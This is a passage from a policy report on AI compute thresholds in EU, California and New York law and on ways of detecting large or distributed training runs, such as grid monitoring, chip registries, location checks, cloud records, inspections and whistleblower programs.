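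A training threshold is therefore least effective against misuse that needs only a few very good answers, such as help with a biological weapon. Ord makes the same distinction about stolen models. Heavy inference makes a model less attractive to steal for someone who wants to run it at scale, but a thief with only a few dangerous tasks could find more models good enough for them.

Ord also expects heavy inference to make export controls, customer checks and data center monitoring less effective at limiting the spread of AI, since more companies and sites can provide inference. Kryś and colleagues are more confident in export controls. The disagreement shrinks if we separate small-scale use from large-scale use. A country with few chips could run a strong model on a few problems, but it couldn't offer that model to its whole population or use it to automate much of its economy.

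#### Models that stay inside the company

Developers can also use heavy inference during training. A model uses a lot of computing to solve many problems, and its successor is trained to give equally good answers with less. This computing counts toward the threshold, but Ord is concerned that the EU rules require oversight only when the model goes on the market, which would let a company keep a much stronger model for itself without anyone outside knowing.

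*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites a legal analysis with a different reading of the EU law, in which the AI Act covers internal use with only narrow exceptions, though nobody has worked out how the duties would apply in practice. SB 53 is clearer. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. The largest developers must also send the state summaries, usually every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

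Ansari proposes regulating inference directly and examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models. Fifteen rely on technology that a major provider already uses commercially. But he considers none of them adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and they largely can't reach people who run a downloaded model on their own hardware.

### Comparing the repairs

#### Revising the threshold

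A compute threshold serves two purposes that would require lawmakers to move it in opposite directions. To keep covering models as capable as those that take 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, they would have to lower it as training methods improve. If the compute needed to reach that capability fell threefold a year, the threshold would be about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP after four years, which 360 H100s could reach in 100 days. To cover only the largest models, lawmakers would have to raise the threshold as training runs grow.

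A construction freeze would slow the growth of the largest training runs, so a fixed compute threshold would stay close to the frontier for longer. But better methods would keep making today's abilities achievable with smaller runs.

In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU's compute threshold within months. Experts and EU governments wanted an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, and the threshold was still 10²⁵ in July. The European Commission (2025) has published six expert reports on classifying models, including one on training compute thresholds.

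Proposals for international agreements show how little consensus there is. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which specify thresholds. These four would prohibit training above levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The strictest would also regulate training from 10²² FLOP, which would cover every internet pretraining run discussed earlier, including Pluralis-8B. Two proposals also limit computing speed, to 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A developer can stay under a speed limit by training for longer, which isn't possible with a limit on total compute. At 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the reference run would take 116 days.

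Ord considers a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to make good use of long answers. This would cover some small reasoning models, but it would lose much of the simplicity that makes thresholds attractive. About 290 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, so the rule could apply to many more developers.

Rules could also set the threshold in dollars, so the amount of compute it corresponds to would change with prices. The original RAISE Act combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a minimum of $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. At 2025 cloud rates, 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $120 million, so the two tests nearly matched. Falling prices would let developers train larger models before reaching $100 million, but a freeze could raise prices. If rental prices doubled, $100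 million would pay for only about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a law with only the dollar test would cover smaller runs.

#### Duties on developers

A rule can instead apply to a company because of its size or spending and cover everything it develops. The rule then still applies if the company splits a training run, distills a model or uses more inference. It could also cover models the company never releases, and Ord thinks the need for more openness about these models may strengthen the case for such a rule. Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan have proposed regulation of this kind.

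New York has moved partway toward this approach. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the state dropped its compute-based definition of a large developer and adopted California's revenue test. But both states' laws still cover only developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A company with $10 billion in revenue whose largest model took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train would have no duties under either law.

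The revenue test also misses developers with a lot of money but few sales, such as a new company with rich investors. California's legislature acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose serious risks and that the state may then need another law. A test based on research spending would catch a well-funded new company, but probably not a decentralized network with thousands of separate contributors.

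#### Duties tied to capability tests

Testing what a model can do addresses the concern behind compute thresholds most directly. Rules based on such tests would cover a distilled model, an unusually efficient model or a small model with a large inference budget if it scored high enough. In the EU, the Commission can already designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, even if its training took less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

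However, tests come late. A developer can calculate training compute before a run starts but can only predict how the model will perform. In the EU, a provider's duties begin when its model meets the compute threshold, but a designation takes effect only when the Commission informs the provider. A capable small model could be on sale for months before then. Test results also depend on how much computing the testers allow for each answer, so Ord recommends assuming a large inference budget.

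California's yearly review is likely to favor compute for similar reasons. The agency must consider whether developers can tell in advance whether the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. A FLOP count meets the first criterion well and the second reasonably well, while test results depend on access to the model and the testers' skill.

The EU's standard for high-impact capabilities is also set relative to the most advanced models. If a freeze slowed progress at the frontier while methods kept improving, more small models would catch up and could qualify for designation. The Commission would then have to test many more models from many more developers.

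Ord and Ansari would both keep compute thresholds as a first screen and add other checks for the models they miss. The EU's power to designate models makes this possible without a new law. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no equivalent, so a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations stays outside their frontier rules however capable it is.

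## Checking for large training runs when the hardware is scattered

An authority can enforce a compute threshold on a training run only if it knows about the run, and at present it mostly relies on developers to report their own runs. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to check the compute figures developers report.

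*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that rules based only on the size of individual clusters leave a gap. The study comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Rahman recommends whistleblower programs, chip tracking, forensic accounting (following large purchases through financial records) and cluster thresholds that count memory as well as computing speed.

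Ansari rates 20 measures by how close they are to practical use. The table gives the ratings for those that could help an authority learn of a large run.

| Check | What it shows | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power use and heat | Where large computing sites are | Ready, but needs engineering to single out AI |
| Chip registry | Who holds each chip | Needs engineering; analysis of trade data is ready |
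| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Software needs engineering; tamper-resistant hardware needs research |
| Cloud usage records | How much computing each customer uses | Ready |
| Cloud identity checks | Who the customer is | Needs engineering and cooperation between providers |
| Operation counters on chips | How much computing a chip has done | Needs research |
| Physical inspections | What is inside a building | Ready |

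### Large sites

Satellites can readily detect computing sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, according to a figure Parshall cites. That is enough power for roughly 6,000 to 8,000 H100s. If a developer split the reference run into 20-megawatt sites to stay below a limit on construction, satellites could still detect every site.

A nonprofit like Epoch AI can afford this kind of monitoring. A construction freeze would make it easier, because the authority could start from a list of existing sites and any large new building with heavy cooling equipment would stand out.

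However, an image can't show what the chips are doing, or whether two distant sites are training the same model. Power records help somewhat, since training draws a lot of power for weeks at a time. Ansari warns that climate simulations and other heavy computing can look similar, and found no published study of how often power data would lead to false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues, whose more recent work Parshall cites, could tell training from inference by the rhythm of a facility's power use. For a known site, an authority would probably learn more from the owner's usage records than from the electricity meter.

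### Smaller loads on the power grid

Parshall, of the Canary Institute, examined whether the US power grid could reveal sites far too small for satellites to detect. The smallest site had 16 H100s. Its servers would draw about 16 kilowatts on average and its cooling about 10 more, for a total of 26 kilowatts around the clock. An average American household uses 1.2 kilowatts, so the site would use about as much power as 20 homes.

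The steadiness of the load is as telling as its size. Engineers measure it with the load factor:

load factor = average load ÷ peak load

Most businesses close at night and have a load factor of around 0.5, while a site that trains continuously has one close to 1. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States draw more than 25 kilowatts on average, which is too many for an authority to visit. But in a sample of 796 buildings averaging over 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9, and a model of the whole US building stock contained almost none. The sample wasn't random, but both results suggest that checking load factors could greatly shorten the list before any visits.

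Utilities already have much of the data. About 85% of commercial meters in the United States are smart meters, and most of these record use every hour or every 15 minutes. Utilities can also compare the power entering a line with the total on the meters it supplies, and any difference points to a load that the meters missed. On the Caltech campus, where Parshall tested this comparison, switching on a 26-kilowatt load would cause a change five to seven times as large as the usual background variation.

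Utilities have found loads of this size before. In British Columbia in the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year at some 4,000 sites. Parshall estimates each site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts. The provincial utility compared readings from about 9,000 devices to locate the thefts, and eventually cut them by more than 80%. A utility in Washington State found home cryptocurrency mines in 2018 by looking for sustained jumps in electricity use. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, about a seventh of what the 16-chip site would use.

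People have also objected to such searches, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued over the Sacramento program. Electricity records can reveal when people are home and what they do there, and a customer with high use may have a legal reason for it. The Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches, gives businesses less protection than homes. Inspectors can sometimes enter a business with an administrative warrant, which doesn't require evidence of a crime. Since a 16-chip site would stand out clearly on a residential meter, Parshall thinks an authority could concentrate on commercial and industrial customers.

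The method has technical limits too. It covers only power from the public grid, and it depends on measurements that the authority can trust. Parshall found no public data from the monitors that utilities use at the start of their local lines, so the Caltech results may be better than a typical utility could achieve. More efficient chips will draw less power, and some sites will need a visit to identify what is using the electricity.

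### Registering chips and clusters

A chip registry would give every advanced chip an identity and record who holds it, from the factory until its destruction. An authority could then notice when one organization, or several connected ones, had acquired enough chips for a large run, even if the chips were in many different buildings. The registry would need reports from manufacturers, sellers and owners. Ansari considers a registry practical because few factories make advanced chips. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen made chips with features smaller than 14 nanometers, which include all leading AI chips.

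A complete registry would be hard to build. The world probably has around 40 million H100-equivalents, most of them sold without any such record. A registry that covered 99% of them would still miss 400,000, more than the reference run needs. Those chips would presumably have many unconnected owners, which makes the gap less worrying than its size suggests. But a registry that started with new chips would take years to become useful.

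Smuggling leaves another gap. On December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

Forensic accounting could detect some of what a registry misses. Computing equipment for the reference run costs roughly $10 billion, and a private company would struggle to keep a purchase that large out of its accounts or hide it from its banks, suppliers and auditors.

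MIRI's draft international agreement would require registration of clusters as well as chips. As Parshall describes it, owners would have to register any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 standard H100s. The memory limit restricts how large a model an unregistered cluster can train.

These limits are far below the roughly 2,900 H100s that would reach the EU's threshold in 100 days. Under the MIRI draft, a university with three standard H100 servers would have to register, and so would a business with a single server of eight B200s, which equals about 18 H100s. Participants in the Covenant-72B run would have had to register, since each was expected to have such a server, but so would many laboratories and companies that do no notable training.

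### Checks built into chips

#### Location

A registry records where a chip should be, and a location check tests whether it is there. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip can't be farther away than

maximum distance = 300,000 kilometers per second × reply time ÷ 2

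If a chip responds to a server in Frankfurt within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometers away and can't be in China. A slow response proves much less, because network congestion might have caused the delay. Checks from several servers narrow down the chip's location.

Ansari cites a study by Brass and Aarne estimating that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. In *Tracking AI Chips*, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) call the cost feasible "but non-trivial". They prefer this method to other ways of finding chips remotely, but would use it to generate leads for physical inspections, and they think its shortcomings have had too little attention. They recommend letting companies test different systems first and having a certified outside party run the servers, since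 a chip seller has a conflict of interest.

*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have already demonstrated the method on H100s. Nvidia also has its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia will require it for cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out GPUs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, uses the tool's records in its audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, which would be less than 1% of the world's AI computing capacity even if all of them were Blackwell chips.

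Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the act would require a security mechanism on advanced chips before export, which could include regular location checks, and would make exporters report credible signs of diversion. In July, *Tech* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, carried a report that the act was headed for the Senate's annual defense bill, where it was still under consideration in mid-November.

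The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately said the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm this. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* objects instead that built-in location checks would give attackers a new way into the computers that use the chips, including those of American allies. The CSET proposal for a certified operator might reduce that risk but wouldn't remove it.

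The main weakness for compute thresholds is that a chip's location doesn't show how it is being used. A chip can be where its owner declared it and still be part of an unreported training run.

#### Counting operations

A counter on each chip would address this. If every chip kept a trustworthy record of its operations, an authority could add up a run's total no matter how many sites took part. H100s already have counters, but Nvidia designed them to help engineers find problems, not to resist tampering. Designs for secure counters exist on paper, and one would take up less than 1% of an H100's area.

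Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such counters, and that widespread use would take another four years. If work had started in April 2026, the counters would become common between late 2031 and 2034. They would also need a way to link operations on different chips to the same model.

### Cloud customers

To bill customers and prevent fraud, cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, and often how much power and network capacity the work takes. In tests with cooperative users, software using this kind of data identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Ansari notes that accuracy drops when a run involves several providers.

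Egan and Heim have proposed that providers count each customer's chip-hours and flag those who reach a set fraction of a legal threshold. Providers wouldn't need to look at anyone's data or code. California's and New York's laws set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilization, so a warning at one-tenth of the threshold would come after 7 million. This should take little extra work because providers already have the numbers, though they would have to share them to catch a run split among several providers.

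Identity checks let the authority learn who is conducting a training run. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal (reproduced in Justia, 2024) would have required them for foreign customers who open or keep accounts with American providers.

A narrower rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the center will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop customers from getting around export controls by renting chips in third countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

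The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to work as a unified whole, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains. A customer that rents 400 H100s at each of two linked sites is therefore over the limit. Regulators would need to count capacity this way for distributed training, and a law on large runs could use the same method. However, the present rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters, regardless of whether it is training a model. It also doesn't cover companies that own their chips and use them only for themselves.

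All these checks give governments and cloud companies more information about what people do with computers. Sastry and colleagues warn that such records could expose trade secrets and that an oppressive government could misuse them. Counting chip-hours is much less intrusive than inspecting a customer's work, so it makes sense to start with that and ask for more only above a high threshold.

### Inspections

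An inspector can see what is in a building, which none of the remote checks can fully establish. Inspection needs no new technology, only trained people and a legal right of entry. It is expensive mainly because it takes so many people, so its cost depends on how well other evidence narrows the list of sites to inspect.

Even random visits can work if a run uses many sites. Suppose it uses k sites among N possible places, and inspectors visit n of those places. If a visit always reveals a site that is there, then

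chance of finding at least one site ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^k

The more sites a developer spreads a run across, the more likely inspectors are to find part of it. If the run uses 100 of 200,000 possible places, inspectors need about 5,900 visits for a 95% chance of finding at least one site. If it uses 1,000, they need only about 600.

Parshall calculated how many random inspections a year the United States would need for a 95% chance of finding at least one undeclared site within two years. The ranges reflect different assumptions about the hardware.

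| Size of the run (FLOP) | Comparison | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | EU threshold | 37,000 to 40,000 |
| 10²⁶ | California and New York thresholds | 5,600 to 7,400 |
| 10²⁷ | Reference run | 460 to 900 |

OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Finding a run as large as the reference run would take a small fraction of that effort, while finding one near the EU threshold would take more. If inspectors recognized a site on only three out of four visits, they would need about a third more visits.

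How certain detection has to be depends on what a developer stands to gain. A developer that weighs the odds will follow the rules if

chance of being caught ≥ gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If the finished model is worth nine times the penalty, the chance of detection has to be at least 90%. A fine that is small compared with the value of a frontier model would require almost certain detection. Raising the chance from 95% to 99% takes about 1.4 times as many inspections, so raising the penalty may be cheaper.

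### Whistleblowers

Whistleblower programs need no equipment and can begin as soon as a law protects whistleblowers. They also suit scattered hardware, since every extra site brings more people who might notice something. Parshall estimates that even a 16-chip site needs a technician about once a year, and electricians, internet providers and building staff may also see the equipment.

Rewards give whistleblowers a reason to speak up. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, so the program costs little when it collects nothing. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would offer rewards for information on illegal chip exports. The Senate passed the bill in May and sent it to the House, according to New Kerala (2026). The bill deals with exports, so rewards for reporting an undeclared training run would need a separate law.

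A tip's usefulness depends on what the employee knows. A technician who replaces a broken GPU may not know what the chip was computing, but an engineer on the training team would. Whistleblower protection therefore has to cover the developer's own staff as well as the people who maintain the hardware.

### National laws and international agreements

For a national law, Ansari favors checks that use what companies and agencies already have, mainly cloud records, customer identity checks and licenses for large runs. A government can compel providers in its territory to cooperate. Other governments could adopt the same standards without a treaty, much as they coordinate rules against money laundering through the Financial Action Task Force, whose members review one another's compliance.

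A treaty has to work between countries that don't trust each other. Ansari considers registries, power monitoring, inspections and operation counters well suited to a treaty, but the counters don't exist yet. Parshall's fine-grained grid monitoring suits a national law better than a treaty, because a foreign inspector would have little reason to believe another government's meter data. Large loads that satellites can confirm are a more realistic basis for power monitoring between rivals.

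| Check | Under a national law | Under an international agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Works now | Works now, across borders |
| Grid monitoring | Suitable if the law allows access to meter data | Limited mostly to large sites |
| Chip registry | Covers chips made, sold or held in the country | Needed to account for chips worldwide |
| Location checks | Possible as a condition of export | Importing countries would have to accept them |
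| Cloud customer checks | The best fit, and nearly ready | Possible through shared standards |
| Inspections | Possible with a warrant or as a license condition | Essential, but only with each country's consent |
| Whistleblower rewards | Suitable, and quick to introduce | Little protection for people in a hostile state |

Sovereignty is the main objection to the international versions. Countries that import chips may see location checks as a form of American control, and would object even more to a mechanism that let another government switch their chips off. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for such proposals, inspects nuclear sites with its members' consent and can't disable the sites remotely.

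A country acting alone could find most large runs within its borders through its cloud companies, its own inspectors and the developers' staff. Only an international agreement could give inspectors access to sites in a rival country, or make every country register clusters as small as those in the MIRI draft.
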